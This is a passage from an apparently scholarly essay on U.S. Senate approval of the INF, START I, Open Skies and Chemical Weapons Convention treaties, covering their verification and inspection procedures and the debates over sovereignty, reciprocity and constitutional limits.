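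The Foreign Relations Committee's version, the Biden Condition, named after Senator Joseph Biden, made officials' authoritative testimony the basis for interpreting the treaty. Robert Byrd, the Democratic majority leader, replaced it on the floor with a compromise that dropped a direct reference to the Constitution. The compromise required the president to follow the "common understanding" he and the Senate shared when it consented, and to get the Senate's approval for any change. The Senate adopted it on May 26 by 72 votes to 27, with 20 Republicans in favor and Hollings the only Democrat against. Byrd said this question mattered more than the treaty itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*.

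Arlen Specter, a Republican from Pennsylvania, protested that presidents would now negotiate one treaty with a foreign power and another with the Senate. Wilson proposed an amendment under which no interpretation would bind the United States unless it bound the Soviet Union equally. The Senate tabled it by only 53 to 45, almost on party lines. Byrd was furious and warned Republicans that Reagan would not have his treaty in time for the summit if they continued. Specter tried twice more the next day and lost both times by wider margins.

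Reagan welcomed the Senate's consent but questioned, in a June 10 letter published by the Reagan Library (1988), whether the condition was constitutional. He argued that the committee's report ranked officials' statements to the Senate above the intent of the two parties, the negotiating record and the way the parties later applied the treaty. He said this could give a treaty different meanings under international and American law, and could place restrictions on the United States that did not apply to Moscow. He also denied that the Senate could change the Constitution's division of powers by attaching a condition to a treaty. The practical disagreement was small, since Reagan accepted that authoritative statements could bind a president if the Senate had relied on them, and he promised not to reinterpret the INF Treaty.

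This was a dispute between branches of the American government. Wilson's amendment comes closest to a sovereigntist complaint, because he did not want the United States more tightly bound than its adversary. But the extra restriction would have come from the Senate, a constitutional institution whose authority sovereigntists want to protect. Each side also made the kind of argument one might expect from the other. The Democrats insisted on the Senate's constitutional role, while Reagan and Specter appealed to international law, and Specter accused the Democrats of its "annihilation" on treaty interpretation.

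### Why the margin was so wide

The Moscow summit, which began on May 29, affected the timing of the vote more than the outcome. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies INF; Dole and Byrd to Fly to Moscow* reported that as many as 90 senators had expressed solid support beforehand. The deadline had more effect on the amendments, because every day of debate risked embarrassing Reagan in front of Gorbachev. It also gave the Democrats bargaining power. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* described the language on interpretation as a concession the administration made to get a quick vote.

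The treaty needed only 15 of the 42 Republican votes it received. Approval required 66 of the 98 senators who voted, and 51 Democrats voted yes. The other 27 Republicans could have voted no without defeating the treaty, although they would have embarrassed a president of their own party.

A yes vote was easy to defend because the treaty required Moscow to destroy roughly twice as many missiles as the United States. By Pell's count, it would eliminate 1,667 deployed Soviet warheads and 429 American ones. The small scale of the cuts probably also helped, since a senator who distrusted Moscow was risking only a small part of the American arsenal.

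Politicians acted as if the treaty had strong popular approval, though that is harder to measure from the votes. The House, which has no role in approving treaties, endorsed this one by 393 to 7 in April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). A diplomat recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that both parties wanted the treaty in an election year, the Republicans as proof that Reagan's military spending had brought peace.

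Allied governments also influenced the Senate. Senators who visited NATO capitals reported almost unanimous support for ratification and a fear that rejection would cause a grave crisis in the alliance. This was awkward for conservatives who opposed the treaty for the sake of Europe's defense.

The administration had also involved senators early. After three arms control treaties in a row failed to win Senate approval in the 1970s, Dole and Byrd set up a bipartisan Arms Control Observer Group in January 1985 to follow the talks in Geneva. Its members could question American negotiators before the text was final, and the diplomat recalls that his colleagues cultivated a core group of well-informed senators throughout. Wallop, however, belonged to the Observer Group and still opposed the treaty.

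## How did START I survive the Soviet breakup and pass in 1992?

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I on July 31, 1991. Unlike the INF Treaty, it cut the long-range missiles and bombers at the center of both arsenals, and it gave foreign inspectors more to inspect on American soil. Within five months the Soviet Union had dissolved, leaving its long-range weapons in four countries. The Senate still approved the treaty by 93 votes to 6, almost the same margin as for the INF Treaty in 1988.

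### What START I limited and how the parties would check

The treaty allowed each side 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, with no more than 6,000 warheads on them. Congressional Digest's *Arms Limitation Treaties Timeline* gives a limit of 4,900 warheads on all ballistic missiles. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992), the public findings of a classified study, lists narrower limits. Each side could keep 154 heavy missiles carrying no more than 1,540 warheads, and could put no more than 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles. The combined payload capacity of a side's missiles could not exceed 3,600 metric tons. Only the Soviet Union had heavy missiles, and START I halved the SS-18 force that Nitze and Rowny had complained about in SALT II.

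The INF Treaty had five main kinds of inspection. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* counts twelve in START I, including three kinds of exhibition. Each side had to display its missiles for the other to measure. Under the U.S. State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*, mobile missiles also carried unique identifiers that inspectors could read to tell them apart.

START I largely settled the dispute over encrypted telemetry that SALT II had left unresolved. Each side had to broadcast its missile-test data unencrypted and hand over tapes of the data and the information needed to interpret them. A few exemptions let a side encrypt some data or store it in a capsule on the missile. The Intelligence Committee did not expect these exemptions to cause major problems. Analysts could tell from the data how many warheads a missile had released, or simulated releasing, in a test, so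 they had high confidence in how many warheads to attribute to each type of missile.

Portal monitoring expanded less than Washington had wanted. The United States could post monitors at Pavlograd in Ukraine as well as at Votkinsk. Moscow could post its own at a Thiokol plant in Promontory, Utah, that assembled the first stage of the Peacekeeper missile. American negotiators had pressed for monitors at factories making solid rocket motors, which would have made it harder to build mobile missiles in secret. The Soviets resisted, and Washington dropped the demand in return for Soviet concessions on the American B-1 and B-2 bombers.

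### Counting warheads under covers

Test data could not show how many warheads sat on a particular missile in its silo. In September 1990 Moscow declared that every deployed SS-N-18 submarine missile carried only three warheads, and American intelligence could not determine whether that was true. START I therefore allowed each side ten visits a year to look at the front end of a missile and count the warheads.

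The host country did not want inspectors to see the design of its reentry vehicles, the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections*, an annex to the treaty, explains how inspectors could count them without seeing them. For example, an American team might choose a silo holding an SS-18, which the treaty counted as carrying ten warheads, and the Russian crew might decide to show the missile's front section in a nearby building.

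1. The inspectors check the silo's coordinates on a satellite receiver, because many silos look alike from ground level. According to the U.S. State Department's *Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol*, the host supplies the receiver.
2. An escort takes them to a place no more than 50 meters away. From there they can see the silo's upper edge and anything that enters or leaves the area.
3. The crew opens the silo door at a time of its own choosing. From then until the front section is out, the escorts must show that no vehicle or container leaving the area holds a reentry vehicle.
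4. The inspectors look inside the van that will carry the front section, to make sure that it is empty. If the crew detaches the front section inside the silo, two inspectors may look in for one minute to confirm that it has come away completely.
5. The team follows the van to the building without losing sight of it. The inspectors check the viewing room for other reentry vehicles, then either watch the exits or seal them.
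6. Out of their sight, the crew removes the missile's nose shroud and puts covers over the reentry vehicles and the platform that holds them. The inspectors have already seen the covers and measured any hard ones.
7. The inspectors look at the covered front section for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five meters away, and count the shapes.
8. They search the room and the space under the shroud, in case the crew took a reentry vehicle off while working unobserved.

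If the inspectors counted eleven shapes and the escort said one was not a reentry vehicle, the escort had to prove it. According to an official analysis of the treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a lack of radiation would not be enough proof, because a reentry vehicle counted even if it had no nuclear weapon inside.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the procedure showed only that a missile did not exceed the maximum for its type, so an SS-18 with six warheads passed just as one with ten did. The sample was also small. If inspectors chose at random and 5 percent of missiles carried extra warheads, ten visits would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one such missile, and thirty visits over three years would have a nearly 80 percent chance. This roughly matches the Intelligence Committee's stated expectation that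 the visits would help American analysts judge "over time" whether missiles in silos carried too many warheads.

### Where the host could refuse

START I gave inspectors much weaker rights at places that neither side had declared as missile sites. Suspect-site inspections, meant to catch secret assembly of mobile missiles, applied only to an agreed list of facilities. For any other place, a party could ask for a "special access visit". The host could take time to prepare the site, negotiate what the visitors would see, offer some other way to settle the concern, or refuse.

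The Intelligence Committee asked what would happen if Moscow wanted to visit a private company that had no defense contracts. The administration replied that it would consult the firm and, if the firm and the government both agreed, arrange a visit "consistent with Constitutional protections". It did not expect such a request. The committee also obtained an assurance that the treaty should not jeopardize companies' trade secrets.

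This exchange addressed the objection that Robert Bork later made to the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a search that the owner agrees to does not normally violate the Fourth Amendment. But it also weakened verification, because Moscow could refuse requests too.

Washington protected its own forces elsewhere in the treaty. Officials told the committee that they had given "avoiding intrusiveness" more weight than better checks on bombers, partly because bombers mattered more to American forces than to Russian ones. The United States also insisted on keeping sea-launched cruise missiles out of the treaty, and Moscow kept out the Backfire bomber, which had annoyed critics of SALT II. A separate political commitment covered each weapon, but no one could inspect compliance.

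At the sites open to inspection, officials prepared much as they had for the INF Treaty. The On-Site Inspection Agency, with the Air Force and Navy, made more than 60 practice inspections and advisory visits. START kept the earlier treaty's escorts and equipment checks. It also kept the right to object to individual inspectors, which the U.S. State Department's *Inspection Protocol* sets out.

### Four countries in place of one

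Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on November 25, 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved a month later. Most of its long-range weapons were in Russia, but Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, Kazakhstan had SS-18 silos and Belarus had mobile SS-25s. If Russia alone had inherited the treaty, American inspectors would have had no right to enter missile bases in the other three countries. Treating all four as equal successors would have avoided that problem, but might have implied that the United States accepted three new nuclear powers.

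The five governments reached a compromise in Lisbon on May 23, 1992. Under the *Lisbon Protocol* (1992), Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine together took on the Soviet Union's obligations. Russia would remain a nuclear power, while the other three promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. In letters to Bush, the leaders of those three also promised to eliminate the strategic arms on their territory. They had seven years to do so, the same period START I allowed for its reductions, according to NTI, a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. In *Message to the Senate Transmitting a Protocol to the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, Bush (1992) asked senators to approve the protocol as an integral part of START I.

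That autumn, the four states had still not agreed how to divide the costs, and nobody knew whether all of them would have to approve every decision of the treaty's joint commission. Friction or poor coordination among the new states had already delayed American INF inspectors twice. Ukraine wanted a veto over any use of the weapons on its soil and said it would destroy its missiles itself rather than send them to Russia. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought problems of this sort were more likely than deliberate cheating.

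### The Senate's doubts and its conditions

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on 14 days between February and June 1992, according to the dates in its *The START Treaty* (1992). In his testimony, *Arms Control* (1992), Kosminsky, a defense analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, asked who America's treaty partners now were. He also argued that arms control had failed to deliver stability, since American land-based missiles would be slightly more vulnerable even under START.

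The Intelligence Committee's findings were favorable but qualified. The United States could count deployed missiles in silos, submarine missiles and bombers with "virtual certainty". It would have trouble counting cruise missiles, the warheads actually on some missiles, and above all mobile missiles in storage. The director of central intelligence said he could neither confirm nor refute Moscow's figures for missiles that were not deployed. He doubted that the Soviets had hidden several hundred, but a smaller number was possible.

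The Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that such cheating would have little military effect. The committee asked them how many hidden missiles would matter, preferably before anyone estimated how many Russia could hide, but they declined to say. As in 1979, officials could use the instruments to measure the uncertainty, but they still had to decide whether to accept it.

*Executive Calendar*, the Senate's official agenda, records that the Foreign Relations Committee sent the treaty to the floor on September 18 with conditions and declarations attached (Hackett 1992). The most far-reaching condition, from Joseph Biden, called for the president to seek, in any further agreement to cut strategic arms, an arrangement to monitor each side's stockpile of nuclear weapons and the plants able to produce material for them, including through reciprocal inspections. Senators therefore voted for a text that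 asked for foreign access to some of the most secret places in the American nuclear complex. It is hard to say how many of them took this seriously, and START II, signed three months later, contained no such arrangement.

### Six votes against

Opponents had only a few days on the floor. On September 29 the Senate voted to limit debate and rejected two amendments by Malcolm Wallop. A third failed the next day. The final vote came on the morning of October 1.

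The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992) lists the six senators who voted no. Jesse Helms, Ernest Hollings, Steve Symms and Wallop had also voted against the INF Treaty. The other two, Robert Smith of New Hampshire and Larry Craig of Idaho, were Republican newcomers. Smith had succeeded Gordon Humphrey, the only other senator to vote against the INF Treaty, so the holders of all five of those seats voted against START. Orrin Hatch, whom the Los Angeles Times (1991) had listed among the senators who regularly voted with Helms on arms control, voted for START, as he had for the INF Treaty in 1988. Of the 43 Republicans, 38 voted yes, and the treaty needed only 11 of their votes to pass.

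Wallop's amendments are the best guide to the opponents' reasons. According to Senate summaries, one would have limited the treaty's effect until the president certified that all land-based missiles with several warheads had been eliminated. Bush and Boris Yeltsin had agreed in June to ban those missiles in a later treaty, so START I would have had to wait for its successor. The other amendment, aimed at the weakness that most worried the Intelligence Committee, would have imposed a similar delay until the parties eliminated their non-deployed missiles. Both concerned the weapons Russia would still have, and neither would have barred Russian inspectors from Utah.

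The list of votes offers less evidence about the other five. Helms and Symms had argued against the INF Treaty by citing Soviet cheating, and they had no need to change that argument in 1992. Hollings had objected in 1988 mainly to the loss of conventional cruise missiles. That doesn't explain his vote on START I, which did not restrict those missiles.

### Did Moscow's weakness make inspectors easier to accept?

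The collapse made senators more tolerant of gaps in verification. The Intelligence Committee wrote that if the Soviet Union were still united, aggressive and militarily effective, the same gaps "would prompt much more concern". The director of central intelligence doubted that the new states could run a sophisticated cheating program amid so much disorder, with the press and legislators now asking questions. The committee was less trusting of Russia's intentions and warned that the country's biological weapons program, which might still be running, showed that the military could violate a treaty with or without civilian leaders' approval.

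It is less clear that the collapse changed any votes. In August 1991, before the collapse, the Los Angeles Times reported that experts expected the treaty to win approval eventually. The Senate had approved the INF Treaty by nearly the same margin when the Soviet Union was much stronger. Kosminsky's testimony suggests that Moscow's weakness also worked against the treaty, because a less dangerous opponent made arms control seem less necessary.

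The Senate had to wait for the Lisbon Protocol to settle which states the treaty bound. Senators then had a new reason to vote yes, because START I had become the means of removing nuclear weapons from three countries. The committee considered the risk of new nuclear states one of the greatest concerns raised by the breakup. A senator who thought the inspections mediocre could still want the treaty to reduce that risk.

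The Soviet collapse changed little on the American side of the bargain. The committee still saw "a continuing need" to guard against spying under cover of inspections. Four countries now had the right to send inspectors instead of one, and the committee's concern about this change was whether the four could coordinate. This slightly weakens the idea that conservatives would accept inspectors only under a treaty between two states. The evidence is limited, though, because the four countries replaced a single party and no international agency was involved.

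### Two years' delay, then fifteen years of inspections

Belarus and Kazakhstan approved START I as it stood. Ukraine's parliament approved it in November 1993 with 13 conditions that would have let the country keep many of its weapons, and Washington and Moscow rejected them. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send its warheads to Russia in return for security assurances and reactor fuel, and its parliament then dropped the conditions. According to NTI's *START I*, the treaty took effect on December 5, 1994, more than two years after the Senate's vote. Warhead inspections could not begin for another 165 days, so the first ones came in May 1995.

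Helms chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee by the time it recommended START II, with six conditions and seven declarations, in *Senate Executive Report 104-10*. The Senate approved the treaty by 87 votes to 4 in January 1996, but it never took effect, and Russia declared it void in June 2002.

The parties to START I reached its final limits on schedule in December 2001. By the time the treaty expired in December 2009, American teams had carried out more than 600 inspections in the former Soviet Union, and Russian teams more than 400 in the United States. The covers caused some of the longest arguments. American officials complained in 2005 that Russia's covers, and the way crews fitted them, had sometimes hampered inspectors trying to count reentry vehicles. Washington also pressed Russia in the joint commission to confirm that escorts had to prove any claim that an object was not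 a reentry vehicle, and Russia confirmed it.

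## Why did Republicans first accept and later leave the Open Skies Treaty?

The Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly unarmed planes with cameras over one another's entire territory. George H. W. Bush signed it in March 1992, eight months after START I, and the Senate approved it without opposition the following year. Donald Trump, who had withdrawn from the INF Treaty in 2019, took the United States out of Open Skies in November 2020. His administration complained that Russia broke the rules and gained more from the flights than the United States did. It did not cite American sovereignty as a reason, although the treaty exposed far more of the country to foreign observers than START I had.

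### From Eisenhower's offer to Bush's treaty

Dwight Eisenhower first proposed at a Geneva summit on July 21, 1955, that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other photograph their territory from the air without limit. According to *Open Skies*, a study of the proposal, Eisenhower wanted to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the plan as an "espionage plot", according to *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*. He had some grounds for suspicion, because American bomber planners badly needed target data.

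In October 1955, Eisenhower told the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, that he would accept a Soviet proposal for control teams on the ground if Moscow accepted the flights, according to a chronology published by ICAAD, a human rights group. Moscow still refused, but a Republican president had offered to admit foreign inspectors more than 30 years before the INF Treaty.

Bush revived the idea in May 1989 and extended it to American and Soviet allies. By then both superpowers had satellites, so the offer was mainly a test of Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness. The Congressional Research Service's 2000 report *The Open Skies Treaty* quotes Bush's argument that Soviet acceptance "would reveal their commitment to change".

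At first the Soviet Union wanted to close large areas to the flights on national security grounds. It dropped this demand in November 1991, three months after a failed coup in Moscow, on condition that it could require visitors to use a Soviet plane. NATO wanted cameras that could distinguish objects 7.5 centimeters apart, but the Soviet Union secured a limit of 30 centimeters, which later protected American bases too.

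The Senate Foreign Relations Committee expected the treaty to be "of marginal direct benefit to the United States", since American satellites already took better pictures. The treaty would mainly benefit European countries without satellites, which could now watch their neighbors themselves. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993) advised the government to limit its flights to save money. The Senate gave its consent on August 6, 1993, and the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Open Skies Treaty* (1993) called the decision unanimous. Russia and Belarus took much longer to ratify, so the treaty entered into force only on January 1, 2002.

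### Flights, cameras and quotas

Each member had to accept up to a fixed number of flights a year, roughly in proportion to its size, and could make no more flights than it had to accept. The United States had a quota of 42, and Russia and Belarus shared a quota of 42. No country could use more than half of another's quota, so Russia could make at most 21 flights a year over the United States, and it asked for only four in the first year. NATO members agreed informally not to fly over each other.

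Planes could carry still cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and radar, but nothing that intercepted communications. Cameras were limited to a resolution of 30 centimeters, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck, though usually not one model of tank from another. The limits for infrared and radar were looser, at 50 centimeters and three meters. All the equipment had to be commercially available to every member, so that no country would depend on Russian or American technology.

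### One Russian flight, from notice to film

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) sets a deadline for each step of an observation flight. Suppose Russia wants to photograph the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, and the submarine base at Kings Bay, Georgia. A round trip from Dulles airport, outside Washington, could pass over both and stay well within the 4,900 kilometers the treaty allows for a flight from there.

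On Monday at 8 a.m., Russia notifies the United States and every other treaty member of an observation flight. The notice gives the arrival time, the crew's names and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. The plane lands at Dulles on Thursday at 8 a.m., after the minimum 72 hours' notice. Its sensors have covers that nobody can remove from inside the plane.

The Russians now hand over their route and altitude. American officials have four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. They can cite bad weather, a closed airfield or a breach of the treaty's rules, but they cannot put any place off limits. If the route crosses airspace made dangerous by something like a firing range, the Americans must suspend the dangerous activity or suggest another altitude, route or time. If the two sides still disagree after eight hours, the Russians can cancel without losing a flight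 from their quota.

The plane can take off no earlier than Friday at 8 a.m., 24 hours after the Russians submit the plan. An American alert system warns bases and defense contractors near the route, so they have about a day to move equipment indoors or postpone a test. Meanwhile, American experts search the plane for hidden sensors.

Two American monitors and an interpreter join the flight, with another monitor for each sensor station if the plane is large. They watch the altitude because a camera takes sharper pictures from lower. The plane has priority over ordinary air traffic, but it cannot circle a base or send images to the ground. The plane must finish by Monday at 8 a.m., 96 hours after it arrived.

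After the flight, the two sides seal the film in containers. If the Russians develop it at home, they must do so within ten days of leaving, and two American officials can watch. The United States receives a copy. Russia sends every member a report on the flight within a week of leaving, and any member can buy copies of the pictures.

Flights began before the treaty took effect. In June 1995 a German plane made trial flights over the United States, the first time a foreign military aircraft had unrestricted access to American airspace. A Russian plane came for training in August 1997. By October 2019 the members had made about 1,500 flights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020).

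### Why this is a hard test for sovereigntism

The INF Treaty and START I gave inspectors firm rights only at listed sites. The Open Skies Treaty had no such list and covered private factories and farms as well as bases. It also gave rights to more than 20 countries instead of one, and it created an international body, the Open Skies Consultative Commission, that could approve new kinds of sensors without a treaty amendment and therefore without a Senate vote.

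A sovereigntist could object that the commission might authorize more powerful sensors without Senate review. The Intelligence Committee warned of this and recommended a condition to prevent it. The Senate then required the president to notify it 30 days before agreeing to any such change. But the committee was concerned more about security and privacy than about foreign authority. The commission could act only if no member objected, so it could not impose anything on the United States.

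The committee also asked whether the government could constitutionally let a foreign country photograph private property. The executive branch replied that the Supreme Court had generally not treated observation from the air as a "search" under the Fourth Amendment. Robert Bork's objection to inspectors entering private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention was therefore much weaker against planes flying overhead. The committee pressed the White House about trade secrets, and the White House promised to look for ways to warn companies that did no defense work.

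The Senate consented to the Open Skies Treaty unanimously in August 1993, even though five of the six senators who had voted against START I were still in office, including Jesse Helms and Malcolm Wallop. Bill Clinton was president, so Republicans were not protecting a president of their own party, although Bush had signed the treaty. The vote suggests that sovereigntists did not object to every multilateral treaty that gave foreigners access. But overflights are less intrusive than inspectors inside a building, and senators may have given little thought to a treaty they considered minor.

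### The case for leaving

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) summarizes the reasons that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Defense Secretary Mark Esper gave Congress on May 22, 2020. They accused Russia of violating the treaty since at least 2011, and they emphasized three restrictions:

- Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometers.
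- It banned flights within 10 kilometers of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it occupies. The treaty kept planes that far from the border of any country that was not a member. By applying this rule, Russia treated the two regions as independent states, although Georgia was a member.
- In September 2019 it refused to let an American and Canadian flight observe a military exercise.

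Critics also complained that Russia learned more from the flights than the United States did. Military officers had raised this under Barack Obama. In 2015 the head of U.S. Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, called the treaty a critical part of Russian intelligence collection against the United States. Pompeo went further and alleged that Moscow appeared to be using the pictures to choose infrastructure targets in the United States and Europe.

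Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, argued in The Washington Post in December 2019 that the treaty "gives Russia a spying capability it wouldn't otherwise possess". He thought the United States could leave without harming its ability to watch Russia, and could spend the money on equipment for its troops. Hosting and making flights had been expected to cost the Pentagon $20 million to $25 million a year, a very small part of its budget.

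### What the treaty's defenders replied

Defenders accepted that Russia had broken some rules but thought the treaty was still worth having. The Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty Pullout An Irresponsible National Security Misstep* called it an especially important tool in responding to Russian aggression against Ukraine. One reason is that governments can openly show pictures taken on treaty flights, whereas Washington is often reluctant to release satellite images that might reveal what its satellites can do. Eliot Engel, the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that leaving would divide the United States from its allies.

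Some Republicans had also defended the treaty. In 2018 Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska joined two Republican congressmen from her state in welcoming money for it, and said in a press release that the treaty increased transparency and stability. They had a local interest, since the American observation planes were based in Nebraska.

NATO disputed the claim about infrastructure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The claim had some basis, because the Intelligence Committee had warned in 1993 that the flights could supply data useful for targeting, though it judged that the data would probably have little value. Russia had its own satellites, and the locations of most major American installations were public knowledge.

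The argument about better satellites was a good reason to think the treaty unimportant, but it has a similar weakness, because senators already knew it when they approved the treaty. The administration did address the problem of allies without satellites by offering them American images to fill the gaps.

### A dispute over 120 days

Congress had tried to slow any withdrawal. A House draft of the 2020 defense bill would have barred the Pentagon from spending money on leaving unless the two secretaries certified either that Russia was in serious breach and that every other member agreed, or that leaving served national security and that the other members had been consulted. The final law required only that they notify Congress 120 days before giving notice to the treaty's members.

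The administration told Congress on the same day that it gave notice. JURIST's *Trump administration withdrawing from open skies surveillance treaty* (2020) describes a letter in which Engel and Adam Smith, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, called this a violation of the law. The treaty required six months' notice, so the withdrawal took effect on November 22, 2020. If the administration had waited the extra 120 days, the withdrawal would have taken effect in March 2021, after the next presidential inauguration.

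The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the waiting period was unconstitutional. It reasoned that the president alone carries out treaties and speaks for the country abroad, so he alone can use a treaty's exit clause. This was the opinion of the executive branch's own lawyers, not a court. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* explains that Congress later took a different view on NATO, passing a law in 2023 that bars the president from leaving the alliance without the consent of the Senate or an act of Congress.

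Joe Biden had opposed the withdrawal, but his administration told Moscow in May 2021 that it would not rejoin. Russia had announced in January that it would leave too. It had asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of Russia to Washington, and was not satisfied with their answers. Russia's withdrawal took effect on December 18, 2021.

### Sovereignty, reciprocity or intelligence?

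Trump explained the withdrawal in terms of reciprocity. "Russia didn't adhere to the treaty," he said, according to The Washington Times (2020), "and so until they adhere to the treaty, we will pull out". He also saw a good chance of a new agreement, and Pompeo said the United States might reconsider if Russia complied fully. Someone who opposed foreign flights on principle would not have made that offer, since Russia would still have flown over the United States while complying. It is possible, though, that neither man expected Russia to accept.

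Cotton wanted to keep Russian planes away from sensitive bases. This was a form of control over entry, but his reason was secrecy, so his argument would have applied even if Russia had obeyed every rule. The American intelligence agencies had given the same reason in 1987 when they narrowed the INF inspections.

Pompeo's statement raised Georgia's sovereignty rather than that of the United States. Civil.ge's *U.S. to Withdraw from ‘Open Skies,’ Citing Russian Encroachment on Neighbors’ Sovereignty* reports his complaint that Russia was using the flight ban to present occupied Georgian territory as independent states. The 2019 House draft had given sovereigntists a stronger reason to object, because one of its two routes out of the treaty would have required foreign governments to agree. But the Justice Department objected to the draft because it limited the president's power.

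The best evidence that concern about sovereignty motivated the withdrawal is an official statement from the day it took effect, quoted in the online encyclopedia article *Treaty on Open Skies*. The statement praised Trump for putting "America first" by leaving "outdated treaties". This language is nationalist, but it does not identify any authority that the United States had given up. Reciprocity best explains the timing, because the Senate already knew in 1993 that the treaty had little intelligence value, while the Russian violations came later.

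## Which inspection treaties did run into sovereignty objections?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons worldwide, ran into sovereignty objections because it lets inspectors from an international agency into private American chemical plants. Republican opponents attacked it in 1997 over foreign inspectors, searches without warrants and the theft of trade secrets. The Senate approved it 74 to 26 but attached 28 conditions, and Congress later gave the president a right to refuse inspections. Three other agreements of the period also relied on international inspectors, and each fared differently.

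### A Republican treaty with an international inspectorate

George H. W. Bush presented the first American draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1984, as Reagan's vice president. His administration later finished the negotiations, and his secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, signed the convention on January 13, 1993, a week before Bush left office. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, recounted this history and called the convention "a Republican treaty, born and bred". Its origins were Republican, but the party's defense officials were divided over it. Four former Republican defense secretaries opposed it, including Caspar Weinberger and Dick Cheney, who had held the office while the negotiations were under way.

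The Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons and gives them ten years to destroy any they have, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996). Checking this is harder than counting missiles, because ordinary companies make and use many of the same chemicals. The convention therefore lists the dangerous ones in three schedules, according to the risk they pose and how much industry needs them. Companies declare what they do with these chemicals, and inspectors make routine visits to check the declarations. A supporter told the Senate that the rules would affect some 2,000 American industrial facilities, according to the Congressional Record (1997), though many would only have to file reports. By comparison, the INF Treaty had opened 31 American sites to inspection, most of them military.

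The inspectors work for the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague. They come from many countries and report to the organization, whereas Soviet inspectors reported to Moscow.

The convention also allows challenge inspections, which come close to the "anywhere, anytime" access that Washington had backed away from in 1987. Any member can ask the organization to inspect any place on another member's territory, public or private. The organization's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It can negotiate over the boundary of the site and the extent of access, but must let them inside the boundary within 108 hours of their arrival. The inspection can last up to 84 hours. Managed access rules let the host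 protect sensitive items, but it must grant as much access as it can, taking account of any constitutional obligations on property rights and searches. Unlike START I, the convention gives the host no general right to refuse a visit to an undeclared place.

### What opponents objected to

The first attempt to get the convention approved failed in September 1996, when the Clinton administration asked the Senate to withdraw it from consideration because it lacked the votes. Bower (2008), in *An Invitation to Struggle*, blames weak lobbying by the White House and a letter from Bob Dole, by then the Republican candidate for president, that expressed reservations about a treaty he had earlier supported. Bower considers the letter a calculated move to deny Clinton a success before the election.

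When debate on the Chemical Weapons Convention resumed in April 1997, Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, summarized his case against it by saying, "It is not global, it is not verifiable, and it will not work." He complained that Libya, Iraq, Syria and North Korea would not join, that Russia was already cheating, and that two articles on trade and assistance would help Iran acquire chemical technology. These were security arguments, much like those he had made against the INF Treaty.

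He also made an argument about control over entry that he had not used in 1988. The convention, he said, would let inspectors from China and "rogue states, such as Iran," descend on American businesses, go through confidential documents, question employees and take away samples. American police could not do that without a warrant. His other complaint was about freedom to set policy. When supporters warned that other countries would go ahead regardless, he objected to "letting Belgium and Luxembourg and France and Bangladesh dictate our national security policy".

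In 1988 Helms protested that the INF Treaty forbade Americans to search for hidden missiles. In 1997 he thought that the convention gave foreigners too much access to American firms and still could not detect cheating. Biden found this contradictory and told the Senate that opponents demanded more verification, then refused it "because to verify intrudes upon your sovereignty". The two complaints can be consistent, however. If honest companies in Delaware open their doors while a government like Iraq's hides its work in a shed, the inspections burden Americans and find little.

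Jon Kyl of Arizona, another leading Republican opponent, proposed a domestic law as an alternative, with American penalties for acquiring or using chemical weapons. Biden praised the bill but pointed out that it bound no other country. The bill was close to a pure sovereigntist approach, because it pursued the same goal through American institutions alone.

Activists used stronger language. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Defeat the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) warned of a "UN-style international inspection bureaucracy" and the loss of Fourth Amendment protections, since "UN busybodies" would be able to search factories and even homes without a warrant. Eagle Forum (1997), a conservative women's organization, called the treaty one of the "internationalist ploys" of Clinton and his secretary of state, Madeleine Albright. The inspectors would not work for the United Nations,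 but the activists were right that the text of the convention exempted no type of building from challenge inspections.

### Was the Fourth Amendment a real obstacle?

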